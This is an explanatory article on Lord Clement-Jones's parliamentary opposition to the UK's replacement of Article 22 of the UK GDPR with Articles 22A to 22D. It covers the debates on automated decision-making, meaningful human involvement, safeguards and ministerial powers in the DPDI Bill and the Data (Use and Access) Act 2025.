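# Lord Clement-Jones on automated decision-making in UK data protection reform

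## What did Article 22 protect, and how did the two Bills change it?

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using software to make, or largely make, a decision about a person. Lenders use it to approve or refuse loans, employers to sift job candidates, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for benefits. In the UK, the main legal limits on ADM are in the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the country kept after leaving the EU. Article 22 contained most of those limits until Articles 22A to 22D replaced it in February 2026.

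The Conservative government drafted the new articles in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), which fell in 2024. The Labour government brought back most of the text in the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the DUA Bill), which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the DUA Act).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, opposed this part of both Bills from his party's front bench. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists him as Lords spokesperson for Digital from June 2017 to February 2023, and for Science, Innovation and Technology since then. He has been a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper since 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* page. In a July 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones* archive, he declared an interest as the firm's adviser on AI regulation and policy.

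### The passage of the two Bills

The DPDI Bill reached the Lords from the Commons on 6 December 2023. Peers gave it a second reading, the general debate on a Bill's principles, on 19 December, the last day before their Christmas break according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* summary. Grand Committee, where peers go through a Bill line by line without voting, took place in March and April 2024. Peers debated Clause 14, the ADM clause, on 27 March, and Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) republishes the official record of that debate. The 2024 general election ended the Bill before it reached Report, the stage at which the Lords can vote on amendments.

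Labour introduced the DUA Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. At second reading on 19 November, Clement-Jones called it "the third shot at a data protection Bill", in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). The Conservative measure had already gone through two versions. Grand Committee followed in December 2024 and Report in January 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *exploring the data use and access act*, the Commons and Lords then sent the Bill back and forth before agreeing on a text, and it received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

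The new articles came into force after Royal Assent, through separate regulations. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), which a minister signed on 29 January 2026, set 5 February 2026 as the start date for section 80 of the Act, which contains Articles 22A to 22D, and for Schedule 6, which adjusts other provisions to fit. Automated decisions made before 5 February keep the old safeguards if those safeguards already applied to them.

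### Article 22 as it stood

The old Article 22, in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), opened with a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision had a legal effect on the person or affected them in a similarly significant way. It therefore did not cover trivial decisions, even if they were wholly automated, or significant decisions made by a person.

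Article 22 did not define a legal effect or a similarly significant one, so organisations looked to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the ICO's guidance for the old article, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a legal effect is one that affects a person's legal status or rights, such as entitlement to housing benefit. Automatically refusing an online credit application counts as a similarly significant effect, as does choosing interviewees purely by their online aptitude test scores. Recommending television programmes probably does not.

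The guidance explains "solely" with two examples. Setting a worker's pay for each shift automatically from productivity data is a solely automated decision. If a clocking-in system flags a worker for lateness, but an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, the decision is not solely automated. The reviewer must take an active part and have discretion to change the result. Merely typing in the data beforehand does not count.

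Where the right applied, an organisation could still let software decide alone in three situations:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- domestic law required or authorised it, and also laid down suitable safeguards;
- the person had given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation had to provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 set out the safeguards instead.

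Article 22 gave further protection to special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. Even where one of the three exceptions applied, a solely automated decision could not be based on such data unless the person had explicitly consented to its use or the processing was necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases required suitable safeguards.

### What Articles 22A to 22D say

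According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), section 80 removes the old conditions for decisions that use no special category data but keeps them for decisions that do. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, gives the ICO's shorthand for this change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Clement-Jones and ministers later disagreed about whether the change took away a right.

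**Article 22A**, as enacted in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. A significant decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, a test carried over from Article 22. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The article sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much. The DPDI Bill had the same definitions word for word.

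**Article 22B** contains the remaining prohibitions. A significant decision based even partly on special category data may not be solely automated unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision is based entirely on data whose processing the person has explicitly consented to. The second requires both that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or required or authorised by law, and that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

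The last paragraph of Article 22B covers all personal data. It bars significant decisions made solely by automated processing where the organisation relies, even in part, on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for processing data for purposes on a statutory list, such as detecting crime. An organisation can still rely on the older "legitimate interests" ground, which requires it to weigh its own interests against the individual's. The two Bills barely differ on Article 22B; the DPDI Bill referred to decisions based on "special categories of personal data", while the DUA Act refers to decisions based on the processing of such data.

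**Article 22C** sets out the safeguards, again in effectively the same words in both Bills. They now attach to every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data, whatever legal ground the organisation relies on. (The old list hung on which exception applied.) The organisation, which the law calls the controller, must have measures that:

- give the person information about such decisions taken about her;
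- enable her to make representations;
- enable her to obtain human intervention;
- enable her to contest the decision.

The new list of safeguards adds information to the old minimum list. Organisations already had duties to tell people about ADM under Articles 13 to 15 of the UK GDPR, which cover privacy notices and subject access requests (a person's request to see the data an organisation holds about her). Schedule 6 to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* ties those duties to decisions that need Article 22C safeguards. It also brings requests made under the new articles within the general rules on how organisations must respond to people.

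**Article 22D** gives the Secretary of State delegated powers to fill in or change the law by regulations instead of a new Bill. The two texts differ on this article. The DPDI wording comes from the *Keeling Schedule for UK GDPR DPDI No2 Bill as introduced*, which shows the UK GDPR as the Bill would have amended it. Explanatory notes from UK Parliament describe the same powers in the version that reached the Lords.

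| What regulations may do | DPDI Bill | DUA Act |
|---|---|---|
| Say which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, and which decisions are or are not similarly significant | Yes, and they may amend Article 22A itself | Yes, with no power to amend Article 22A |
| Deal with safeguards | Any "further provision", including what does or does not satisfy the requirements | Require extra measures, add detail to the existing ones (such as how and when), or say what fails to satisfy them |
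| Amend the list in Article 22C | Yes, by adding or varying safeguards, and by removing ones that earlier regulations had added | No |

The DPDI text would have let a minister declare that a given practice satisfied a safeguard, whereas the DUA text lets a minister declare only that it does not. This narrower power was already in the government's own draft, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, as introduced in October 2024. In both versions, both Houses must approve the regulations, under what Parliament calls the affirmative procedure. Whether, and how far, ministers should have such power over the meaning of human involvement became a separate argument.

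The police and other law enforcement bodies work under parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the DUA Act also rewrote. Several details differ. Only decisions with an adverse effect count as significant. For sensitive data, legal authorisation is enough, without the public interest condition. An authority may also withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting national security or avoiding prejudice to a criminal investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Section 50D also includes a power that Labour left out of Article 22D, the power to amend the definitions.

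The intelligence services have their own test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome.

### A loan refusal under the old rules and the new

If software weighs a woman's income and postcode and refuses her online loan application without any employee looking at it, the decision is solely automated. The ICO considers an automatic refusal of credit significant enough to fall under Article 22.

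Under the old Article 22, the lender could let software alone refuse her only if it could show that the automated decision was necessary for entering into the loan contract, it had first obtained her explicit consent, or a law authorised the decision. The notice provisions also required the lender to tell her about its use of ADM. After the refusal, she could ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

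Under the new articles, the lender needs no exception to let the software decide. The first part of Article 22B does not apply because income and postcode are not special category data (assuming the software does not use the postcode to infer, say, her ethnic origin). The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground for processing her data, and that ground cannot be a recognised legitimate interest.

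The lender must now have the Article 22C measures in place. It has to give her information about the decision, and the explanatory notes to the Act allow it to do so through "personalised notifications or general notices", as long as the information is clear, easily accessible and helps her to use her rights. Article 22C sets no deadline for this, but regulations under Article 22D could. She can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal, much as before, but the article does not entitle her to the loan. The notes to the DPDI Bill had said that controllers would have to review a challenged decision and correct a wrongful outcome, but Article 22C itself sets no standard for the review.

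Now suppose the software refuses her because of health data, which it uses alongside her income and postcode. Under the old rules, the lender needed one of the three exceptions and also either her explicit consent to the use of the health data or a substantial public interest. Showing that the decision was necessary for the contract would have met only the first requirement.

The new rules produce a similar result in a slightly different way. The lender can rely on explicit consent, but the decision must be based entirely on data whose processing she has consented to. On that wording, her consent must cover her income and postcode as well as her health record. Otherwise, the lender must show both that the decision is necessary for the contract, or required or authorised by law, and that it meets a substantial public interest condition in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. If the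 lender meets either set of conditions, she gets the same information and means of challenge as in the first case.

If she withholds consent and no public interest ground applies, the lender cannot lawfully use software alone to refuse her based on her health data. The lender can drop that data from the calculation or involve a loan officer. If the officer weighs the software's result and is free to depart from it, the decision falls outside old Article 22 and Articles 22B and 22C. The lender would still need a lawful basis for using her health data, but she could no longer demand the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

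## Did the reform take away a right?

Clement-Jones argued under both governments that the reform took away a right, because ordinary automated decisions, such as the refusal in the loan example, no longer have to fit within one of Article 22's exceptions. Conservative and then Labour ministers answered that the reform made the rules clearer without weakening anyone's protection.

Lord Clement-Jones told Grand Committee on 27 March 2024 that "of course we are in favour of automated decision-making", in the debate that Parallel Parliament republishes. He expected the technology to make a big difference to public services and to many businesses, but said it needed "the right ground rules".

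### From prohibition to permission

Lord Clement-Jones said only a few sentences about Article 22 in his speech at the DPDI Bill's second reading on 19 December 2023. According to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate*, he complained that the new articles would reduce human review. He agreed with the Labour peer Lord Knight that Parliament should instead strengthen Article 22 so that it also covered partly automated decisions. He also wanted it to give rights to anyone affected by a decision, even if the data used to make it came from strangers.

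He made the main argument at the DUA Bill's second reading on 19 November 2024, saying that ADM was "broadly prohibited with specific exceptions" but that the Bill would permit it "in all but a limited set of circumstances" (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024)).

The statute supports him on this, since the only prohibitions left are the two in Article 22B. In *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024), the children's charity 5Rights Foundation similarly read the clause as reducing a general prohibition to one on special category data.

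Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister in charge of the DPDI Bill in the Lords, did not accept that anyone had lost a right. He told the Committee in March 2024 that people could still object to solely automated decisions. He said the right was not absolute, but "it never has been".

He was correct that the right had never been absolute. The old text, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 22*, made exceptions for contracts, legal authority and consent. But an organisation had to show that one of these applied, and for most data it no longer has to. The surviving right to object is harder to find in the new articles. Article 22C lets a person contest an automated decision after the organisation has made it, but not refuse one in advance. The UK GDPR has a separate right to object in Article 21, but it covers only some legal grounds for using data, and an organisation with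 compelling reasons can override it.

Clement-Jones also overstated his side of the comparison. He told the same Committee that British employers would be able to use solely automated decisions, "which you cannot do in the EU". EU employers can use them if they meet one of the exceptions in the EU's own Article 22, whereas British employers no longer need an exception.

### Who has to act, and when

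Ministers called the new safeguards "appropriate" and "robust". Clement-Jones thought them inadequate because ministers could vary them by regulations, none of them had to operate before the decision, and they shifted the burden to the individual, who would have to complain after the harm had happened. He said that neither the Bill nor its accompanying papers specified what information people would receive or how soon, when they could make their case, or how far a human would intervene.

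He made the burden argument best at Report in January 2025, saying in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that the Bill made people responsible for defending their own rights, when companies should have had to "demonstrate why automation is permissible". This describes the change more exactly than saying the burden shifted. Under the old rules, the organisation had to justify using software alone, and the person had to ask for human intervention if she disliked the result. She still has to ask, but for most data the organisation no longer has to justify itself, so keeping the system in check depends much more on her challenge.

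The claim that no safeguard operates beforehand is true of Article 22C, whose measures all concern decisions already taken, but not of data protection law as a whole. Camrose pointed out that organisations must already tell people about their use of ADM, the logic involved and the likely consequences. Labour's minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, mentioned data protection impact assessments in the debate of 16 December 2024, which Parallel Parliament republishes. Organisations must carry out these assessments where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, for example through discrimination.

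She also said that Labour had dropped the DPDI Bill's changes to those assessments. The objection is therefore weaker against the DUA Act than it was against the earlier Bill. But neither a notice nor an impact assessment requires a lender to get consent, or to show that a contract or a law makes the automated decision necessary.

Clement-Jones said that employers were already hiring and firing without any human review, despite Article 22. If so, this is a problem for both sides, because safeguards that depend on employers' cooperation look weak, and the prohibition he wanted to keep had not protected those workers either.

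He proposed a duty on public bodies that would apply before anyone complained. His Amendment 76 to the DPDI Bill would have required them to have "due regard" to using automated decision systems responsibly and minimising harm. He modelled it on the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider equality in their work.

Critics of the reform were still making the burden argument in 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued a call for evidence on data regulation in the age of AI. *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, submitted by the campaign group Privacy International and dated 25 September, raises "the shift in burden from controllers to data subjects" under the Act. Clement-Jones had listed Privacy International among his supporters in December 2024, so its reply is not independent confirmation of the argument.

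### Postcode, nationality and sex

At Report stage, Clement-Jones also said that protection against solely automated decisions would apply "only to decisions made using sensitive data", such as data on race, religion and health. This is wrong as a description of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, because the Article 22C safeguards apply whatever the type of personal data. If software rejects an applicant because of her postcode, she can demand human intervention on the same terms as if it had rejected her because of her health.

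His next sentence was more accurate. He said that decisions based on postcode, nationality, sex or gender would have "weaker safeguards". The safeguards that apply after a decision are the same, but the prohibition on making the decision in the first place is narrower. Ethnic origin and sexual orientation are special category data, but nationality and sex are not, so an employer whose software sifts applicants using nationality or sex no longer needs an Article 22 exception.

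Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded 5Rights, raised a further problem in March 2024 when she asked Camrose how people would use their rights if an important decision rested on their neighbourhood, shopping habits or search results. If a lender's software works out a person's ethnic origin from her postcode, the lender may well be processing special category data. If the software only scores some postcodes lower, and people of one ethnic group live there, Article 22B probably does not apply, even though the result may be much the same for them.

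Equality law covers some of this. Clement-Jones's Amendment 112 to the DUA Bill would have prohibited processing that contravened the Equality Act 2010. Jones, who had tabled the same amendment to the DPDI Bill in opposition, replied as a minister that organisations already had to obey the Equality Act. That is true, and the Act's definition of race includes nationality. At Report, Clement-Jones said this was "not enough to prevent algorithmic bias" and asked for mandatory bias assessments, particularly in the public sector. His point is that a rejected applicant sees only her own result and would struggle to tell whether the software treats women or foreign nationals worse.

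### Safeguards instead of a right

Kidron made the sharpest version of this argument in the March 2024 debate. She told Camrose that safeguards "do not constitute a right" and that people had lost the right not to be subject to an automated decision. She added that if the ordinary safeguards were good enough, the government would not have needed to keep stricter rules for special category data.

Clement-Jones took up the distinction when he wound up the debate, and said it was "extremely worrying" if the government was offering safeguards and not rights. Jones, then speaking for Labour in opposition, had also agreed with Kidron. By November she was the minister defending almost the same clause, and in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) she spoke of "the right to be told about a decision" and "the right to human intervention".

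Both descriptions are partly right. Article 22C places legal duties on organisations, and a person who can insist on human intervention has a right in the ordinary sense of the word. Kidron's contrast goes too far if it suggests that the safeguards are optional. But this right differs from the old one, as the Act's wording shows. The UK GDPR's provision on international company groups used to refer to the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The DUA Act replaces this with a "right to protection" in accordance with the new articles. In the provision on fines, the Act also moves ADM from the list of data subjects' rights to its own entry, with the same maximum penalty.

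Jones argued for the reform on grounds of clarity. She said organisations did not know when Article 22 allowed them to automate a decision or which safeguards then applied, and some added a token human to get round the rules. She said the Bill would set out the safeguards "much more clearly" and discount human involvement that was not meaningful.

She had a point about the safeguards, which no longer depend on which exception an organisation uses. But in December 2024 the Conservative peer Lord Lucas told her he had studied Clause 80 and could not see how it provided the safeguards she described. He asked her to explain it using a job application as the example, and she agreed to write to him. Parliament could also have rewritten the safeguards and kept the prohibition, so the aim of clarity explains Article 22C better than it explains the narrowing in Article 22B.

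### Would looser rules make people safer?

Camrose denied that the reform took away any right. When Clement-Jones asked how "the loosening of safeguards" fitted the government's AI strategy, Camrose also rejected that description and said the clause aimed to make AI safer by being "less prescriptive and more adaptive".

Baroness Harding, from Camrose's own party, asked how that could work. Camrose said that detailed rules encourage organisations to follow a process, whereas a focus on outcomes makes them take responsibility for those outcomes and look for the measures that suit them best. His example was the Bill's plan to replace data protection officers with "senior responsible individuals". Jones then asked where the Bill listed the outcomes. A government whip tried to move the debate along, and Clement-Jones protested that he had not seen such an intervention in his 25 years in the House.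 Camrose conceded that there was "no single list of outcomes for the whole Bill".

Clement-Jones replied that the way people make decisions matters as well as the result, and that he favoured "ethical prescriptiveness". He could have made a stronger argument from the text. Regulating by outcomes may be a sound idea in general, but Article 22C lists procedures and sets no standard for how accurate or fair a decision must be.

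He also doubted that the change was worth much. He told the Committee that the government's impact assessment put compliance savings for AI and machine learning at about £7.3 million, out of £295 million claimed for the whole Bill. That is roughly 2.5 per cent. Camrose offered no competing figure in his reply and said the reforms would give organisations confidence and drive growth.

The comparison weakens any claim that Article 22 was expensive red tape. It is weaker evidence about the reform's overall benefit, because compliance savings include only what organisations no longer spend on following the rules. A firm that automates decisions it previously left to staff might gain far more.

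### Police and intelligence services

Clement-Jones criticised the parallel rules on policing more harshly. In December 2024 he objected that the police would no longer have an explicit duty to notify someone of an automated decision and would only need measures for providing information. In some cases, they could withhold that information. He called it "an affront to justice" for the police to take such decisions "in secret" to a person's detriment. He added that the Bill provided for no course of action afterwards, even if a human review found that the software had been wrong.

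That last complaint is only partly right. A force that withholds the safeguards must still have a human reconsider the decision, but section 50C does not specify what the force must do if it finds a mistake. The person may never learn of the decision, in which case she cannot correct a wrong fact or seek a remedy.

The prohibition has narrowed for the police too. The old section 49 barred them from taking any significant decision by software alone unless the law required or authorised it. The new section 50B keeps that condition only for decisions that use sensitive data, and explicit consent can now replace it.

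Lord Vallance, the science minister, said at Report that law enforcement would continue to use ADM only rarely (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). Rare use makes the change matter less, but it also makes the case for loosening the rules harder to see. In Committee, Jones justified the change on grounds of consistency, saying that leaving the police and intelligence services on different rules from everyone else would cause confusion.

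Clement-Jones's examples do not quite fit the clause. At second reading he named HART, which predicted the risk of reoffending; PredPol, which helped allocate police resources by postcode; and the gangs matrix, an intelligence database. He said all three had produced discriminatory effects. But sending more patrols to a district is not a decision about a particular person, and an officer who weighs a risk score before deciding may be providing meaningful human involvement. The old rules would not have covered many such uses either. The examples offer stronger support for his wider call to regulate partly automated decisions than for keeping Article 22 as it was.

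He also asked the government to reconsider the new definition that applies to the intelligence services. The heading of the section that covers them still contains the phrase "right not to be subject to automated decision-making", but the right no longer applies if the process gives an official an opportunity to influence the decision, even if the official never uses it.

### Three attempts to delete the clause

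Clement-Jones tried to remove the whole ADM clause from both Bills, which would have left Article 22 in place. In March 2024 he opposed Clause 14 of the DPDI Bill with some Conservative support. Lord Kamall had also signed the notice opposing the clause, and Harding thought the policy might turn out to be right but that society should debate it fully first "rather than it sneaking into a Bill". Grand Committee does not hold votes, so Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment and the clause went through.

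He tried again with Clause 80 of the DUA Bill in December 2024. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, backed him and called the weakening of Article 22 a "retrograde step". The Committee again let the clause stand.

At report stage, where he could have forced a vote, Clement-Jones tabled Amendment 33 to remove Clause 80. In response, Vallance promised that the government would require the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions. Clement-Jones called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill", but welcomed the code and withdrew the amendment, so peers never voted on his proposal to keep Article 22. The code may help organisations apply the new articles properly, but it cannot restore the prohibition that Parliament repealed.

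### The warning about EU adequacy

Clement-Jones also warned that weaker rights could lead the UK to lose its "adequacy" status. A country has this status when the European Commission finds that it protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, which allows data to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. In December 2023 he said that the DPDI Bill would undermine the basis of that status. A year later, he named ADM among the DUA Bill's changes that put it at risk, and asked the government to publish an assessment before the EU's review, then due by June 2025.

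Jones replied that the government had designed the Bill with adequacy in mind and that the review was for the EU to conduct. Thomas was not persuaded, saying that one normally has the medical first, "rather than waiting until you are found to be ill". When Clement-Jones raised the subject again at Report, Camrose, by now in opposition, objected that publishing an assessment would mean speculating about EU intentions and might reveal the UK's position. Vallance said that officials had met the Commission four times since the Bill's introduction. Clement-Jones withdrew that amendment too.

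The UK has kept the EU data adequacy status that Lord Clement-Jones feared it would lose. The Commission extended its decisions to December 2025 and then renewed them until December 2031. The renewal included the separate decision on law enforcement data, which he had said the UK would "almost certainly" lose at once because of the Bill's national security exemptions. The Commission looks at a country's data protection as a whole, so the UK could keep its status with a weaker rule on ADM than the EU's. His 2023 warning concerned a broader Bill, which would also have removed the requirement to have data protection officers and cut back record-keeping. Labour left those changes out of its own Bill, so the Commission never had to rule on them.

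## What counts as human involvement, and who should decide?

Articles 22B and 22C do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, however much the decision matters to the individual. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to put someone in the process and describe that person's involvement as meaningful. Clement-Jones wanted Parliament to make that harder, and he did not want ministers to be able to decide by regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

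### A recruiter who confirms rejections in seconds

Suppose an employer's hiring tool scores 2,000 job applicants and marks the lowest scorers for rejection. A recruiter can overrule the tool, but she spends a few seconds on each name and clicks to confirm.

Article 22A does not specify how long she must look or what she must know. Its reference to profiling counts against the employer, because a suitability score is a form of profiling, but the text does not otherwise settle the question.

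Camrose, the minister, told Grand Committee on 25 March 2024 that human involvement had to go beyond "a cursory or rubber-stamping exercise", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Bassam, who was leading for Labour that day, thought Camrose had equated solely automated decisions with rubber-stamped ones, and said that this "gave the game away". But Camrose's reading helps the applicants, because if a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, their rejections are solely automated and they get the safeguards.

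The regulator reads the enacted test the same way. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, describes a manager who concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Candidates whose answers the manager properly considers fall outside the automated decision-making rules, so two people applying for the same job can have different rights.

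Most employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, because they told managers to review the scores and choose candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. An employer who makes this mistake will not offer the safeguards, and a rejected applicant cannot see how long the recruiter looked at her form.

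### The competence test

Clement-Jones's Amendment 110 to the DUA Bill would have changed Article 22A so that a review counted as meaningful only if the reviewer was competent and trained, had an analytical understanding of the data, and had the authority to change the decision.

If the recruiter is a temporary worker who doesn't know how the tool produces its scores, she fails this test, and the rejections are solely automated however carefully she reads the forms. If she is an experienced manager who understands the tool and can overrule it, she has all four qualities, and whether a hasty review by her counts would still depend on the word "meaningful". The amendment would have given applicants a firm argument against an unqualified reviewer but little new against a hurried one. An earlier proposal from the Green peer Baroness Bennett came closer to covering the hurried recruiter, since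 it required that a human had "interpreted, assessed, and was able to intervene in" the decision.

Baroness Jones had tabled the competence test herself. It appears word for word as Amendment 40 in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, Second Marshalled List of Amendments*, under her name, with Clement-Jones as co-signatory. Bassam presented it for her in March 2024. He welcomed meaningful human involvement as one of the DPDI Bill's improvements, but wanted the Bill to explain what it consisted of. Camrose replied that this might vary with use and context, and that ministers could clarify it later by regulations.

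By 16 December 2024, Jones was the minister responding to the same amendment. Clement-Jones said he hoped she would recognise it, along with her old amendment on the Equality Act, now numbered 112. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes also remarked to her that past amendments were returning.

According to Hansard, Jones answered that the Bill already required more than a "tick-box exercise" and that ICO guidance required human involvement to be active. This was a reasonable answer, but she could have given it in March. In an April 2019 blog post, the ICO had already called for reviewers with the "authority and competence" to go against a system's recommendation.

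Camrose had moved the other way. In opposition, he tabled Amendment 118, which required anyone carrying out human intervention to have "sufficient competency and authority". Intervention is a different stage from human involvement, as the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the ADM rules apply. Intervention is the review someone can ask for after a solely automated decision. Camrose said the process would be "not very far from pointless" if the reviewer lacked the knowledge or power to put things right.

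Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrongful outcome, but she saw no need to specify their qualifications in the Bill. Clement-Jones withdrew Amendment 110, and Camrose did not press Amendment 118.

### Partly and predominantly automated decisions

Clement-Jones also wanted the safeguards to cover decisions in which a person played some genuine part. In March 2024 he offered the Committee two ways to do this.

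Amendments 39 and 47 to the DPDI Bill would have required public authorities to provide the safeguards whenever a significant decision "meaningfully involves" automated processing. A decision would have met that test if the decision-maker might have decided differently without considering the software's output. Private organisations would have stayed under the "solely" test.

If the recruiter worked for a council, this test would almost certainly have covered her rejections. It would also have covered the decisions of a colleague who spent an hour on each application, as long as the score might have changed the outcome. At a private company, the same amendments would have given the applicants nothing new.

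Further amendments made the same change for law enforcement, and could have covered the police risk scores that Clement-Jones criticised. But the test was so wide that an official who consulted one automated score among twenty documents could have triggered the full set of safeguards.

His Amendment 48 was simpler and applied to every organisation. It would have replaced "solely" with "predominantly" in Article 22C. He told the Committee that it was easy to avoid Article 22 by "slipping in some sort of token human involvement", and that "meaningful" was very difficult to define. Kidron supported him for the same reason. In December he proposed the idea again as Amendment 114 to the DUA Bill, which he described as in line with the ICO's 2021 recommendation but less radical.

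Under this version, the applicants would not have to show that the recruiter's glance was meaningless. The safeguards would apply because the tool made most of the decision. They would probably also apply if she read each form properly but relied mostly on the score. But Amendment 48 did not define "predominantly", and many cases would have been harder to classify. For example, it is unclear how to measure the software's share of a decision when a recruiter uses a score to draw up a shortlist and then interviews everyone on it.

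Camrose replied that predominantly and partly automated decisions "already involve meaningful human involvement", and that the general duties of fairness and transparency still covered them. Jones gave almost the same answer in December and said she agreed with Camrose about keeping a binary rule "rather than muddying the water".

This was a bigger reversal for her than the one on competence. Her Amendment 49 to the DPDI Bill would have extended the safeguards to decisions based "solely or partly" on automated processing, a wider scope than anything Clement-Jones proposed for private companies. She told the Committee in December that the safeguards were meant for cases where meaningful involvement was lacking, but did not explain why she had wanted them to go further.

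The ministers were right about token involvement. A decision with only token human involvement already counts as solely automated, so the Bill did not need the word "predominantly" to cover the hurried recruiter. When he wound up the December debate, Clement-Jones said it was "perfectly proper" to regard a decision without meaningful human involvement as predominantly automated. This rather weakened his case, because if the word meant no more than that, his amendment would have changed nothing.

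A better argument for a wider rule is that a person can take a real part in a decision and still lean heavily on a score, and the applicant may need an explanation and a second look just as much as if nobody had been involved. Neither minister answered that point. They could fairly say that a wider rule would have cost more, because many organisations use software to help staff make decisions and would have had to set up a review process for all those decisions.

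Clement-Jones did not move Amendment 114 in Committee, but he returned to the subject at Report in January 2025 with Amendment 28. According to Hansard, Vallance told him that extending the safeguards could leave organisations unsure when they applied, and might deter them from using systems that benefit people. The government's own test is also uncertain. In Committee, the Labour peer Lord Knight had asked Jones how anyone running an organisation was supposed to judge case by case what was meaningful, when "someone might come after me" for getting it wrong. The Act as passed keeps the word "solely".

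### Letting ministers define the terms

The power to define "meaningful" human involvement may matter more than the power to change the safeguards. If a minister declared that a recruiter's click counted as meaningful involvement, every applicant in that position would lose the safeguards without any change to the list in Article 22C.

The DPDI Bill would have let ministers declare what was or was not meaningful human involvement, subject to the approval of both Houses. Clement-Jones's Amendments 53 to 55 and 69 to 72 aimed to let ministers add protections but not cut them. Amendment 53 deleted the words "is, or" from the power over human involvement, so that a minister could have declared that a quick click was not meaningful, but not that it was. Amendment 54 did the equivalent for significant decisions, so that ministers could have brought a type of decision within the rules but not taken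 one out. Amendments 69 to 72 applied the same approach to the police.

Clement-Jones illustrated the danger with A-level grades. In summer 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to help set students' grades, which caused a public outcry. In the debate of 27 March 2024, Clement-Jones said that if something like this (which he misdated to 2021) happened again, a minister could make regulations stating that the use of the algorithm had no "similarly significant effect" on students. Parallel Parliament republishes his speech.

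The Bill's wording permitted that, although the example is extreme. The minister would have had to consult the ICO and persuade both Houses that grades which decide university places have no serious effect on students. The power also covered only effects similar to legal ones, so a minister could not have used it to exempt a decision that changed someone's legal rights.

The DPDI Bill let ministers make regulations adding to or "varying" the safeguards themselves. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which advises the Lords on the powers that Bills give to ministers, criticised this power. Jones told the Grand Committee that the department had said the power could not weaken people's protection, but that the Delegated Powers Committee was not convinced. She said "vary" means that safeguards "can move in either direction". Her Amendment 58, which Clement-Jones had signed,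 would have barred regulations that reduced the protection in Article 22C.

Camrose insisted that ministers could not remove any of the safeguards in the Bill. When Jones pressed him, he accepted that there was "a risk that they would be diminished" by variation, but said this was not the intention. This effectively conceded the committee's point, since a later minister with other intentions would have had the same power. Regulations could keep a safeguard but remove most of its value, for example by allowing an organisation six months to arrange a human review. Clement-Jones withdrew Amendment 53 and did not move the others.

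Labour's narrower version of Article 22D no longer lets ministers vary the listed safeguards, so Clement-Jones got much of what he had asked for on that point.

Lord Clement-Jones did not get what he wanted on the threshold. The current text of *Rights of the data subject* still allows regulations to provide that there "is, or is not" meaningful human involvement in the cases they describe. Amendment 53 would have cut back that wording. Ministers can also still declare that a type of decision is not similarly significant, which is the power at issue in the A-level example.

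### The Uber drivers

In December 2024 Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, used a Dutch case to show why the threshold matters. Uber drivers had challenged the company's "robo-firing" system, under which a machine identified alleged fraud and the drivers lost their work without an appeal. According to Colville, people had taken some part in the process, but the court considered this little more than "a purely symbolic act", and Uber had not made clear how qualified and knowledgeable they were. The court found too little evidence of meaningful human intervention and held that Article 22 applied.

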